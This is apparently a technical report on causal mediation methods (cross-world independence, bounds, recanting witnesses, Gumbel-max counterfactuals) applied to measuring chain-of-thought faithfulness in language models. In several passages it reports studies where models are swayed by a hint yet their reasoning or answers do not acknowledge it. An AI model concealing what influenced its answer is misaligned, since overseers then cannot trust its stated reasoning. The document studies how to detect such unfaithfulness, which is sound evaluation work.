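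More data of the same kind would not help. Imagine a second population in which half of the inclined people and half of the others buy ivermectin. The numbers in the table and the overall rate of ivermectin use stay the same, but the formula's 0.45 is now correct. The two populations have different natural direct effects, and no experiment on A, M and Y can distinguish them. Robins and colleagues prove the general result similarly, by shifting ivermectin use between the two groups while keeping the total constant.

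Researchers could detect the problem by experimenting on the clinic itself. If they opened a clinic for people who had already chosen whether to buy ivermectin, 18% of the buyers would have poor vision, compared with 30% of the people given it in the trial. This experiment splits the treatment A into two parts, the clinic and the random assignment of ivermectin, and changes only the clinic.

Andrews and Didelez offer a second example, in which the treatment is knee replacement, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a gene that slows people who don't have the surgery and worsens scarring in those who do. They acknowledge that nobody has found a gene with all the necessary properties, although separate studies have linked genes to walking speed and to scarring.

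They also simulated how large an error this gene could cause in the formula. With a yes-or-no outcome, and over the range of values they considered plausible, the error was at most about 0.04. An error of that size can still be most of the effect. In one case, the natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. Errors of this kind may often be small in absolute terms, but the simulation covers only one way the assumption can fail.

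### What the data show without the assumption

Without cross-world independence, the data still limit the natural direct effect to a range. For a mediator and an outcome that are each either 0 or 1,

P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = P(Y(1, 0) = 1 and M(0) = 0) + P(Y(1, 1) = 1 and M(0) = 1)

Within the single-world model, the data give the probability of each event but not how often the two events in a pair coincide. If their probabilities are p and q, they must coincide with a probability of at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. Applying these limits to both terms gives bounds that Robins and Richardson published in 2010:

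lower bound = max(0, P(M=0 | A=0) + P(Y=1 | A=1, M=0) − 1) + max(0, P(M=1 | A=0) + P(Y=1 | A=1, M=1) − 1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)

upper bound = min(P(M=0 | A=0), P(Y=1 | A=1, M=0)) + min(P(M=1 | A=0), P(Y=1 | A=1, M=1)) − P(Y=1 | A=0)

Suppose 40 out of 100 people would have the mediator without the treatment. Under treatment, 30 people would have the outcome if nobody had the mediator, and 80 would have it if everybody did. Without treatment, 30 people would have the outcome. The natural direct effect depends on which people make up the 30 and the 80 under treatment.

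| People with the outcome under treatment, with the mediator at M(0) | Lowest | With independence | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Among the 60 with M(0) = 0** | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| **Among the 40 with M(0) = 1** | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| **Total out of 100** | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| **Natural direct effect** | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The independence assumption spreads the 30 and the 80 evenly across both groups, which gives the formula's value of 0.2. At the lower extreme, all 30 people who would have the outcome without the mediator belong to the group that has the mediator, so none of them count. Without the assumption, the data don't determine whether the direct effect is positive or negative. The same inequalities produced the range of 0.10 to 0.37 for the hint's natural direct effect in the running example.

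Statisticians disagree about whether these bounds are sharp, meaning that some population consistent with the data reaches each end. Breum and colleagues call them valid but "not necessarily sharp", because adding two sharp bounds doesn't always produce a sharp one. But a proof by Robins and colleagues shows that they are sharp for a single yes-or-no mediator. The two unknown quantities are the share of people with the outcome in each row of the table, and the proof shows that each can take any value in its range whatever the other is. Both can therefore be at their lowest, or at their highest, in the same population. With two mediators in sequence, however, the bounds can fail to be sharp. Breum and colleagues found cases in which bounds that allow for ordinary confounding were tighter at one end than bounds that assume there is none, which could not happen if the bounds that assume no confounding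 were sharp.

They also calculated bounds for a real trial, in which infants at high risk of peanut allergy either ate or avoided peanuts until age five. Among 530 infants who initially had a negative skin test, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts developed the allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. The mediator was whether the ratio of two antibodies in the blood was above average. The direct effect is the extra risk of allergy from avoiding peanuts if each infant's ratio stayed what it would have been had they eaten peanuts.

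| Assumptions | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|
| Random treatment, no ordinary confounding, cross-world independence | 0.066 |
| Random treatment, no ordinary confounding | −0.015 to 0.256 |
| Random treatment only | −0.322 to 0.413 |

Under all the assumptions, more than half of the total effect of 0.118 bypasses the antibodies. Without cross-world independence, the direct effect could be zero. Breum and colleagues recommend reporting all three results, which lets readers see how much a conclusion depends on each assumption. They also suspect that this trial had some ordinary confounding, so cross-world independence isn't the only assumption in doubt.

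Another way to get a single value is to use a different assumption. Robins and Greenland showed that natural effects can be calculated if the treatment changes each person's outcome by the same amount whatever the mediator is, though that amount may differ between people. For the hint experiment, this would mean that adding the hint has the same effect after every trace. Data can refute this assumption, because it implies that the average controlled direct effect is the same for every trace, and in the running example the averages differed. But equal averages would not confirm it, because individual differences could cancel out.

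### Replies to the objection

Pearl derives cross-world independence from the causal graph. In his independent-error model, an analyst who claims that no unobserved factor influences both the mediator and the outcome has already accepted the assumption. Whether the claim is reasonable depends on how the treatment works, and every causal study without full randomisation has to answer similar questions. Robins and colleagues report another argument for Pearl's model, that it is hard to think of a realistic process that satisfies the single-world model but violates his. They offer the river-blindness studies as a counterexample.

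A defender of Pearl's model could answer that the analyst in that example drew the wrong graph. The inclination to take medicine affects both ivermectin use and vision, and once the graph includes it, the independent-error model correctly implies that data on A, M and Y cannot determine the direct effect. Robins and colleagues agree about the larger graph, but they argue that the analyst could not have learned from the data, or from any further trial on those three variables, that it was needed. The assumption may still be reasonable where researchers know the mechanism well, but they can't use such trials to check that knowledge.

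Pearl also argues that natural effects answer practical questions, such as whether a drug would still work without its side effect. Robins and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which researchers want to predict heart attacks among smokers who switch to nicotine-free cigarettes. They note that this question is about removing nicotine, which doesn't require setting the mediator (high blood pressure). A future trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could show that the mediation formula's prediction was wrong. The example therefore suggests that the question is useful, but it doesn't show that the answer must involve two incompatible worlds.

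*Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects* (Lai, Yu and Huang, 2025) proposes adding more mediators to the model. This is meant for cases such as a drug that changes patients' weight, which affects both blood pressure (the mediator) and the risk of stroke (the outcome). A variable like weight, called a recanting witness, makes cross-world independence fail even in Pearl's model, because a patient's weight with the drug is related to the same patient's weight without it. Measuring weight doesn't solve the problem, since we can observe only one of the two values for each patient.

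Lai and colleagues would treat weight as a second mediator and estimate separate effects for the different paths. They compare this to controlling for confounders, where researchers can never prove that they have included every important one but can include enough to reduce the bias. The method still assumes that no similar variable is missing, or that a missing variable's values with and without the treatment are independent. Separating every path requires a stronger assumption, that a patient's weight with the drug is independent of their weight without it. That is hard to believe, because people who are heavy without the drug will usually be heavier than average with it.

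The proposal also doesn't cover every violation. In the river-blindness example, adding the use of immune suppressants as a mediator would not recover the clinic's effect, because the inclination to take medicine would still connect ivermectin use outside the trial with suppressant use inside it. The analyst could get the correct 0.39 by measuring this inclination and applying the formula separately to each group, but would first have to suspect that the inclination mattered.

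Nabi and Benkeser instead look for conditions under which Y(1, M(0)) can be rewritten without reference to two worlds. They introduce a susceptibility marker S, a characteristic that each person has or lacks before treatment. In one of their examples, the treatment is a vaccine, the mediator is infection and the outcome is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that can follow either. The marker must satisfy two conditions:

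- Necessity: people without the marker never become infected, with or without the vaccine.
- Sufficiency: people with the marker always become infected if they don't get the vaccine.

Together these imply that S = M(0), so the marker can replace the counterfactual mediator:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] P(S = 1) + E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0] P(S = 0)

Each term on the right describes vaccinated people in a group defined before treatment. The natural direct effect is then a weighted average of two controlled direct effects, one in the susceptible group with infection present and one in the other group with infection absent.

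The two conditions also imply that the vaccine can prevent infection but never cause it. Nabi and Benkeser have another version for treatments that can cause the mediator but never prevent it, such as a vaccine that produces antibodies. They don't claim that either version is plausible in most settings. The river-blindness studies violate necessity, because people who would not have bought ivermectin receive it in the trial. Even where the conditions hold, rewriting the effect doesn't make it possible to calculate. Researchers would have to observe the marker or make further assumptions, and few medical studies could measure a marker that perfectly predicts who would become infected without a vaccine.

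## Whether the objection holds for a model that can be rerun

A crossover trial without carryover could check cross-world independence, but it fails for patients because nobody can return a patient to an earlier state. This problem doesn't arise for current language models, which *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes as stateless, meaning that they keep no memory of one reply when they start the next. An experimenter can therefore run the trial by transplanting a trace from the plain prompt x to the hinted prompt x' and recording the answer, Y(x', C(x)). Interpretability researchers do something similar inside the network. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes moving components from a run on one input into a run on another, and notes that such experiments compare two computations, unlike Pearl's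 usual interventions, which change a single one.

### Why the average is safe for a whole trace

The mediation formula depends on cross-world independence, which has to be assumed for a patient but follows, for a language model, from how the software samples tokens. This report includes the short derivation.

With the weights and the prompt fixed, only the random numbers used to pick tokens vary from run to run. Let U_C be the random numbers that pick the trace's tokens and U_Y those that pick the answer's. Then C(x) is a function of x and U_C, and Y(x', c) is a function of x', c and U_Y. The software draws U_Y separately from U_C, so C(x) and Y(x', c) are independent for every trace c. The mediation formula then follows without any further assumption:

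P(Y(x', C(x)) = h) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(h | x', c)

The result doesn't depend on the coupling, the rule that relates the random numbers in one run to those in another. An experimenter could reuse the plain run's trace noise for the hinted run's trace, reverse it or draw it afresh, and could do any of these with the answer noise. The expression contains one trace, from x, and one answer, from x', so it doesn't depend on how two traces or two answers are coupled.

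In the river-blindness example, the formula failed because people's inclination to take medicine affected the mediator in one setting and the outcome in the other. No hidden trait like this varies between runs of a model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt. Question difficulty could cause the same problem when runs on different questions are pooled, because a hard question may produce slanted traces and also make the model more likely to follow a hint. But the experimenter knows which question each run answered, and can apply the formula to each question separately before averaging.

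So the statisticians' objection doesn't apply to the average natural effects of a whole trace. Robins and colleagues would presumably agree, because they accept the crossover exception.

### Three conditions on the experiment

The derivation requires fresh randomness for the answer, which an experimenter can lose by accident. If the software restarts from the same random seed after the transplant, it uses the first random number for the answer, because it no longer has to generate the trace. In the plain run, that number picked the first token of the trace. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing a seed doesn't reproduce a run when the amount of text supplied to the model has changed.

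In the running example, the error can lower the natural direct effect from 0.30 to 0.20. Suppose the trace is a single choice, and a plain trace is slanted if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 1/6. The model then gives the hinted answer if its random number falls below that answer's probability, which on the hinted prompt is 0.90 after a slanted trace and 0.30 after an even-handed one. If the same number is used for both choices, every number below 0.30 leads to the hinted answer and every number above it leads to another. The mixed cell is therefore 0.30 instead of 0.40, which lowers the natural direct effect by the same 0.10.

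The experimenter must also transfer only the text of c, so that the model computes everything else in the second run from x' and that text. Copying the internal activations too would carry information about x into the second run and define a different mediator.

Finally, the software must accept c in the position where the model writes its own reasoning, which developers call prefilling. Pasting the trace into the user's message instead changes the prompt, and the model may treat the text as someone else's argument. An experimenter can check the transplant using the composition rule, Y(x) = Y(x, C(x)). If the experimenter puts plain traces back after the plain prompt, the model should give the hinted answer as often as in ordinary runs, which is 10% of the time in the running example. A different rate would mean the transplant itself affects the answer.

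### What one run would have done

Someone investigating a particular reply may want to know whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) points out that courts ask a similar question in malpractice cases, where they consider whether the injury would have happened without the doctor's mistake. Dawid's objection about pairing applies again here, because the answer depends on how outcomes under the two prompts are paired.

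Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.3 on the plain prompt and 0.6 on the hinted prompt. If a is the probability that the same run would give that answer on both prompts, the share of runs that would give it on exactly one is (0.3 − a) + (0.6 − a) = 0.9 − 2a. The two probabilities are consistent with any value of a from 0 to 0.3.

| Coupling of the two runs | Hinted answer on both prompts | Changes to the hinted answer | Changes away from it | All changes |
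|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As similar as possible** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **Independent** | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| **As different as possible** | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The average effect of the hint is 0.30 in every row, but the share of runs that "would have changed" can be anything from 0.30 to 0.90. Among runs that gave the hinted answer with the hint present, the share that would not have given it without the hint is 50%, 70% or 100%, depending on the row. Running the model more often on each prompt would give more precise estimates of the 0.3 and the 0.6 but would not narrow these ranges.

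An experimenter could reply that a model's random numbers, unlike a patient's constitution, can be recorded. The experimenter can then change the prompt, reuse the same numbers, and observe both outcomes. This gives a definite answer, but only about one sampling program. Oberst and Sontag show why with an example of four outcomes, which could be four possible tokens. An intervention changes their probabilities as follows.

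| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **After** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A simple sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, with length equal to the token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a random number. Suppose it picked token 2 before the intervention. If the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same random number picks token 3 after the intervention. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it picks token 4. Each token has the same probability under both samplers, so no user could tell them apart, but they give different answers to what would have happened under the intervention. It is also odd that both switch away from token 2, which was just as likely after the intervention as before.

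Mahale compared ways of sharing noise between runs, using invented token distributions. In one comparison, which used two modestly different distributions over 32 tokens, the runs picked the same token 82% of the time under the best possible coupling. With one shared random number, they agreed 41% of the time if the tokens had a fixed order, and 8.6% if each run sorted its tokens by probability. Mahale warns that the last two figures vary greatly with vocabulary size and the kind of difference between the distributions, and that sorting sometimes increases agreement.

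Mahale uses a simple agent to examine which step of a run mattered. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 at random, a tool call copies that value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. An earlier step affects nothing. In a run where the outcome was 1, Mahale redraws one step and compares the new expected outcome with the old one.

If the steps after the redrawn one use fresh noise, the useless step has a measured effect of −0.5, the same as the retrieval, because rerunning the later steps replaces the random draws that made the original outcome 1. If the later steps reuse their original noise, the useless step's measured effect is zero, as it should be. But on the one run in ten where the tool call reversed the retrieval, the retrieval's measured effect is also zero, because its two influences on the outcome cancel. Changing the retrieval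 while holding the tool call fixed would still alter the outcome.

### Gumbel-max models

To make single-run questions answerable, researchers specify the sampling mechanism in advance. The usual choice, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for medical decisions, is the Gumbel-max model. For each possible token t, the software draws a random number g_t from a Gumbel distribution (for example as −log(−log u), with u uniform between 0 and 1). It then picks the token with the largest value of

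log p_t + g_t

This selects each token with exactly the probability p_t. To find what the run would have done after an intervention, the software keeps every g_t, replaces the probabilities with the new ones and picks the largest value again.

The construction adds a property called counterfactual stability, which means the choice can switch from token i to token j only if j has become more likely relative to i. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the model picks token A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. If the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, a Gumbel-max model must still pick A, whereas a fresh draw would pick B 30% of the time.

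Chatzi and colleagues built this into Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, storing the state of the random number generator at each token to recreate the noise. In their example, the original output gives blue, the colour of the sea, as the model's favourite colour. Changing "blue" to "purple" produces a reply about the colour of lavender if the noise is kept, and a reply thanking the user for asking if the noise is fresh. However, the stability guarantee can fail if the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, which is a common setting.

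Stability is reasonable to want, but it doesn't follow from the data. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain that two causal models can give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals. They prove that if a sampler works by adding independent noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total, the noise must be Gumbel to reproduce a language model's probabilities. They support the assumption that the sampler works this way by appealing to precedent in research on human choices.

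*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as an engineering problem and looks for the mechanism that gives the least noisy estimates. It shows that every causal mechanism amounts to a coupling, and that with two outcomes the Gumbel-max coupling is maximal, meaning that the outcome stays the same as often as possible. For a single draw with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, the outcome therefore changes with probability 0.30, the bottom of the range.

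With more outcomes it may not be maximal. Their formula, applied to the four-token example, gives these answers for a run that picked token 2 before the intervention:

| Mechanism or coupling | Token after the intervention |
|---|---|
| One random number, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| One random number, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 4 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 (77%) or 4 (23%) |
| Maximal coupling | 2 |

Always using the maximal coupling can't settle the matter either. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for turning noise into outcomes gives a maximal coupling for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. Drawing from a maximal coupling requires both distributions, so it describes a pair of runs and can't be the mechanism that produces a single run.

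The choice matters more with real traces, because small differences accumulate. Suppose a hint changes the next-token distribution so slightly that, under a maximal coupling, the two runs have only a 1% chance of diverging at each token. The chance that both traces are still identical after 200 tokens is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Once they diverge, the same noise is applied to different text, and the final answers may be little more alike than in independent runs. We therefore can't infer anything definite from the 0.30 for a single draw about a run with a long trace before the answer.

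Shared noise is still useful for estimating averages. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) proves that two models are more likely to agree with shared noise than with independent noise when answers are one token long and the models' probabilities are sufficiently similar.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* compares two models on one prompt, but coupling also reduces the number of samples needed to compare one model on two prompts. If the model gives a particular answer with probability 0.3 on one prompt and 0.6 on the other, the difference between a pair of answers has a variance of 0.45 when the runs are independent and 0.21 when they are coupled to agree as often as possible, so an experimenter needs fewer than half as many pairs. Coupling changes the precision of the estimate but not the average difference.

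### Scoring only the answers that changed

Many studies of hints implicitly address a single-run question. They select the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, then check whether the traces from those cases mention the hint. A switch is a two-world event because it depends on the model's answers both with and without the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava use this rule for their basic disclosure test, and Chen and colleagues used it in 2025. Young reports average switching rates from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classifies 10,506 "influenced" cases. In 55.4% of them, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint but its visible answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did.

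When the model samples its tokens, this rule also includes pairs whose answers switched by chance. Suppose a hint has no effect, and the hinted answer has probability 0.3 with or without it. In two independent runs, the model gives another answer first and the hinted one second with probability 0.7 × 0.3, so 21% of pairs look influenced. A study that requires traces to mention the hint would count these as unfaithful, even though the hint had no influence to disclose.

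For a given question, requiring a different answer on the plain prompt also doesn't help select the hinted runs in which the hint mattered, because an independent plain run contains no information about the random numbers in the hinted run. If the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.3 on the plain prompt and 0.6 on the hinted prompt, the filter keeps a random 70% of the hinted runs that ended in the hinted answer. Under the coupling that makes plain and hinted runs most similar, half of the kept runs would have ended in that answer without the hint, so a model that disclosed the hint exactly when it mattered would score 50%. Under the coupling that makes them most different, the hint mattered in every kept run.

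Zaman and Srivastava's basic test doesn't use sampling. In another test, they draw 128 samples per question and keep those that end in the hinted answer, so the hint may have had no influence on some of the traces they score. Macar and colleagues compare whole distributions of answers, so they don't have to label any single run as changed.

A filter can distort results even when it uses only one world. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied the practice of testing faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. Let A be 1 if a case passes the faithfulness test and S be 1 if it passes the filter. Then

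average of A among selected cases − average of A among all cases = Cov(A, S) / P(S = 1)

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any filter. The filter is harmless only if passing it is uncorrelated with passing the test.

To measure the gap, Pan and Pan generated arithmetic problems made of linked operations. They gave a model each problem, then a version with one intermediate value changed, and checked whether it answered the changed version correctly. A program computed the correct answers, so they could score every case, including those where the model had got the original problem wrong. On 1,000 problems, GLM-5.3 answered 50.7% of the changed versions correctly overall, and 58.1% when it had answered the original correctly, a gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). The gap was also positive for three other models, at 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, but two of those intervals included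 zero.

The filter selects easier problems, which explains part of the gap. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. They recommend scoring all cases wherever possible. Their experiments concern correct answers, and in their review of 18 papers they list Chen and colleagues' switching rule as a separate kind of selection. The 7.4 points therefore don't estimate the bias in hint studies. The identity still applies to those studies, and the correlation could be large, because whatever makes a model follow a hint may also affect whether it mentions the hint.

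Selecting a subset of runs can also make the mediation formula fail. The trace's noise and the answer's noise are independent across all runs, but not among runs that ended in the hinted answer. If the trace in one of those runs favoured no answer, the random numbers used to draw the answer must have favoured the hint. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) gives a causal graph in which researchers can calculate the average of Y(a, M(a')) for the population but not for a subgroup. An experimenter can still transplant the traces of selected runs and draw new answers, but the result describes those traces with fresh noise rather than what the selected runs themselves would have done.

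### One step of the trace as the mediator

Researchers often want to know which step of a trace carried the hint's influence. If the mediator is a single step M, the earlier steps L become a recanting witness, like weight in the stroke example. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that L is like a witness who has to retract an earlier statement, because isolating the effect through M requires L to stay as it was on the path straight to the answer but to change on the path through M.

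Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) introduced the condition in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* with an example about the AIDS drug AZT. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they weren't on AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so the question involves the same patient's pneumonia with and without AZT. Avin and colleagues prove that no set of experiments can answer it. Experiments can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

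A toy case worked out here shows the same problem in a trace. An early step L chooses centimetres or inches with equal probability, whichever prompt the model receives. A later step M writes a length in the unit that L chose. The answer is correct (Y = 1) if the units in L and M match. In ordinary runs they always match, so the answer is always correct and the hint has no effect on anything.

When L comes from the hinted prompt and M from the plain prompt, the answer is correct if M(x) matches L(x'), which depends on how the two coin tosses are correlated.

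| Coupling of the two runs | Average of Y with L from x' and M from x | Effect outside M | Effect through M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same toss** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Independent tosses** | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Opposite tosses** | 0 | −1 | +1 |

For the whole trace, only claims about single runs depended on the coupling, but here the average does too. An experimenter who pastes M from an independent plain run would report two large, opposite effects of a hint that does nothing. Using the same toss in both runs removes these effects in this case. But if the hint changed the probabilities in L, there would again be many ways to pair the runs, and the model's behaviour wouldn't determine which one to use.

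A different question about M avoids the problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) lists five combinations of treatment values along the paths. Under Pearl's independent-error model, researchers can calculate all of them except the one that requires L under both treatments. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses one of the others, in which L keeps its value under one treatment and M takes the value it would have had under the other treatment given that same L. For a trace, the procedure would be:

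1. Let the model write the early steps l on the hinted prompt.
2. Put l after the plain prompt and let the model write the next step m.
3. Put l and m after the hinted prompt and let the model finish.

With fresh noise at each stage, the probability of the hinted answer is

Σ_l Σ_m p(l | x') p(m | x, l) p(h | x', l, m)

under any coupling, by the same argument as for the whole trace. In the toy case M copies the L in front of it, so Y is always 1 and both effects are zero. The price is a narrower meaning. If the hint slants an early step and M merely follows from it, this procedure attributes none of that influence to M.

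There is a witness only when the mediator leaves out earlier text. Only the prompt comes before the opening portion of a trace, so an experimenter can transplant that portion as safely as the whole trace. Macar and colleagues' experiment with openings of hinted traces therefore needs no assumption about coupling. Each added sentence has a well-defined average effect, given the hinted sentences before it.

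### Greedy decoding and closed models

Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely token, so there is no noise to couple. Each prompt has one trace and one answer, and an experimenter can observe L under both prompts and insert any step into any run. Every cross-world quantity in this section then has a single value. But these values describe a procedure that users may never encounter. Taking the most likely token at each step can produce an unusual trace, and Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse when decoding is deterministic.

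Greedy decoding also does not always produce the same text from the same prompt. Mahale cites a test by He and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged because the results of the calculations depended on how many other requests the server was processing. Software that removes this dependence produced the same text every time. Pan and Pan also got varying replies from a commercial service and kept the first completed one.

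Disturbances in individual runs matter little for averages over many runs, as long as they are unrelated from one run to the next. Replaying a single run exactly requires recorded noise, calculations that don't vary with server load, and the same hardware and software versions. Mahale proposes rerunning the model with nothing changed and not reporting any effect smaller than the differences that appear.

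Outsiders may be unable to estimate even the averages for closed models, which they can use only through a company's service, though the company itself can still run the experiment. If the company hides the trace, outsiders have nothing to transplant, and if it shows only a summary, they would be transplanting a different text. If the service doesn't accept text in place of the model's reasoning, they can't fill the mixed cells.

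## Interventional definitions: setting the trace or redrawing it

Natural effects concern the trace that the same run would have produced under another prompt. Interventional definitions do not require knowing what that run would have produced. Under these definitions, the answer depends on the trace if replacing the trace with another text changes the answer or its probability. The experimenter can choose the replacement or draw it at random from a stated distribution of traces. Either way, the definition describes a single-world experiment that researchers could in principle run on patients as well as on models.

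### Setting the trace

If the experimenter chooses the text, two comparisons are possible. One is the controlled direct effect, which changes the prompt and keeps the trace at c:

CDE(c) = P(Y(x', c) = h) − P(Y(x, c) = h)

The other changes the trace from c to c' and keeps the prompt:

P(Y(x, c') = h) − P(Y(x, c) = h)

In the running example, replacing an even-handed trace with a slanted one raises the hinted answer's probability by 0.54 on the plain prompt and by 0.60 on the hinted prompt.

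Neither comparison requires cross-world independence. Medical researchers still have to assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and the outcome, unless they can assign the mediator at random. With a language model, the experimenter sets both the prompt and the trace, so this assumption holds by design.

Changing the trace tests whether the trace affects the answer, but not whether the hint affects the trace. A model might follow any trace it receives even if the hint never alters the traces it writes. Most experiments that edit traces therefore cannot show that a hint influences the answer through the trace.

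Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the portion eliminated. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, explains that this quantity can't be read as an indirect effect, because it can come from mediation or from interaction and the subtraction can't distinguish them. Suppose the hint in the running example did not change the traces, so that one in six was slanted on either prompt. The total effect would be 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Subtracting 0.35, the controlled direct effect after a slanted trace, leaves −0.05, even though none of the hint's effect passes through the trace. The portion eliminated is still useful for predicting how much of the hint's effect would disappear if a developer forced the same trace on every run.

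### Redrawing the trace

Randomised interventional effects replace the trace with a random draw. Let G(x) be a trace drawn from those the model writes on prompt x, independently of everything else about the run. Then

interventional direct effect = P(Y(x', G(x)) = h) − P(Y(x, G(x)) = h)

interventional indirect effect = P(Y(x', G(x')) = h) − P(Y(x', G(x)) = h)

According to Miles, Robins discussed the average outcome under such a redraw in 2003, and VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins published the most widely adopted version in 2014. These effects became popular because they don't assume cross-world independence and researchers can calculate them even when there is a recanting witness, as long as they have measured it.

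When a whole trace is redrawn on a single prompt, the interventional effects equal the pure direct and total indirect effects, because the sampling noise behind the trace is independent of the noise behind the answer. In the running example, these effects are 0.30 and 0.50, respectively.

The natural and interventional definitions give different results when the mediator is a single step. In the earlier toy case of centimetres and inches, the natural effects depend on the coupling even though the hint does nothing. If the experimenter redraws the later step M from other runs, its unit matches the one chosen in step L half the time, whichever prompt those runs used. Both interventional effects are therefore correctly zero under any coupling.

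When the steps are redrawn, however, the model answers correctly only half the time on either prompt, whereas in ordinary runs it is always correct. Interventional effects add up to the difference between two prompts with redrawn steps, which may not equal the ordinary total effect.

### Truncation, filler and mistakes

The early experiments on reasoning traces set the text by hand. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues described a truncation test, in which the experimenter removes a step and everything after it, then has the model answer from what is left. They also edited the reasoning. In 2024 Paul and colleagues trained small models on counterfactual traces so that the models' answers would follow the reasoning more closely.

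The replacement determines what such a test measures. Filler text, such as a row of dots as long as the trace, removes the words but keeps the extra positions where the model can compute. If the answers stay the same, the model didn't need the words. An inserted mistake keeps most of the words and tests whether one error affects the answer. A counterfactual trace argues for a different answer throughout.

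*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these choices matter by applying three interventions to the same models. It replaced a step with an irrelevant fact and let the model rewrite the rest, replaced the step but kept the later steps, or truncated the reasoning by removing the step and everything after it. The score was the fall in the log-probability of the original answer, averaged over steps. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K school mathematics problems, before the paper's proposed training, the scores were 0.58 for replacement with rewriting, 0.43 for replacement alone and 3.47 for truncation. Truncation thus typically made the original answer about 32 times less likely, while replacing a step reduced its probability by a factor of less than two. Truncation had the largest effect for all three models on all three benchmarks.

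Each of these numbers measures the answer's dependence on a step differently, and none is definitive. Keeping the later steps fixed measures only the step's direct contribution, because those steps may still contain any result it produced. Letting the model rewrite the later steps includes the step's influence on them, but also gives the model a chance to recover from the change. Truncation removes the later steps too, so the effect it measures for an early step includes the effect of losing everything after it.

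### Corrupting one step and cutting the rest

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one reasoning step, deleted all later steps, and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. In a mathematics problem, for example, "15 × 2 = 30" became "15 × 2 = 32". They used 100 problems per task and up to five corrupted versions of each.

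Their measure starts from logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The margin is the highest score of any correct token minus the highest score of any other token. The loss of confidence is then

NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

A value of 100 means that the corruption reduced the margin to zero, and a negative value means that the model became more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues first divide every margin by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Any comparability therefore comes from dividing by the clean margin.

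| Average NLDD | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| **DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B** | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models answered at least 99% of the problems in the table correctly, so these differences did not show up in accuracy. On a third task, closing nested brackets, the average was at most 12.5 for every model.

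Gemma's −52.5 is the most striking result. Ye and colleagues conclude that its traces on the logic puzzles are after-the-fact rationalisations that interfere with an answer it has already computed. That may be right, but the experiment both introduced an error into the trace and shortened it. If long traces make Gemma less confident, deleting the later steps would raise its confidence whether or not the last remaining step was wrong. Cutting the trace at the same place without corrupting it would separate the effect of the error from the effect of length.

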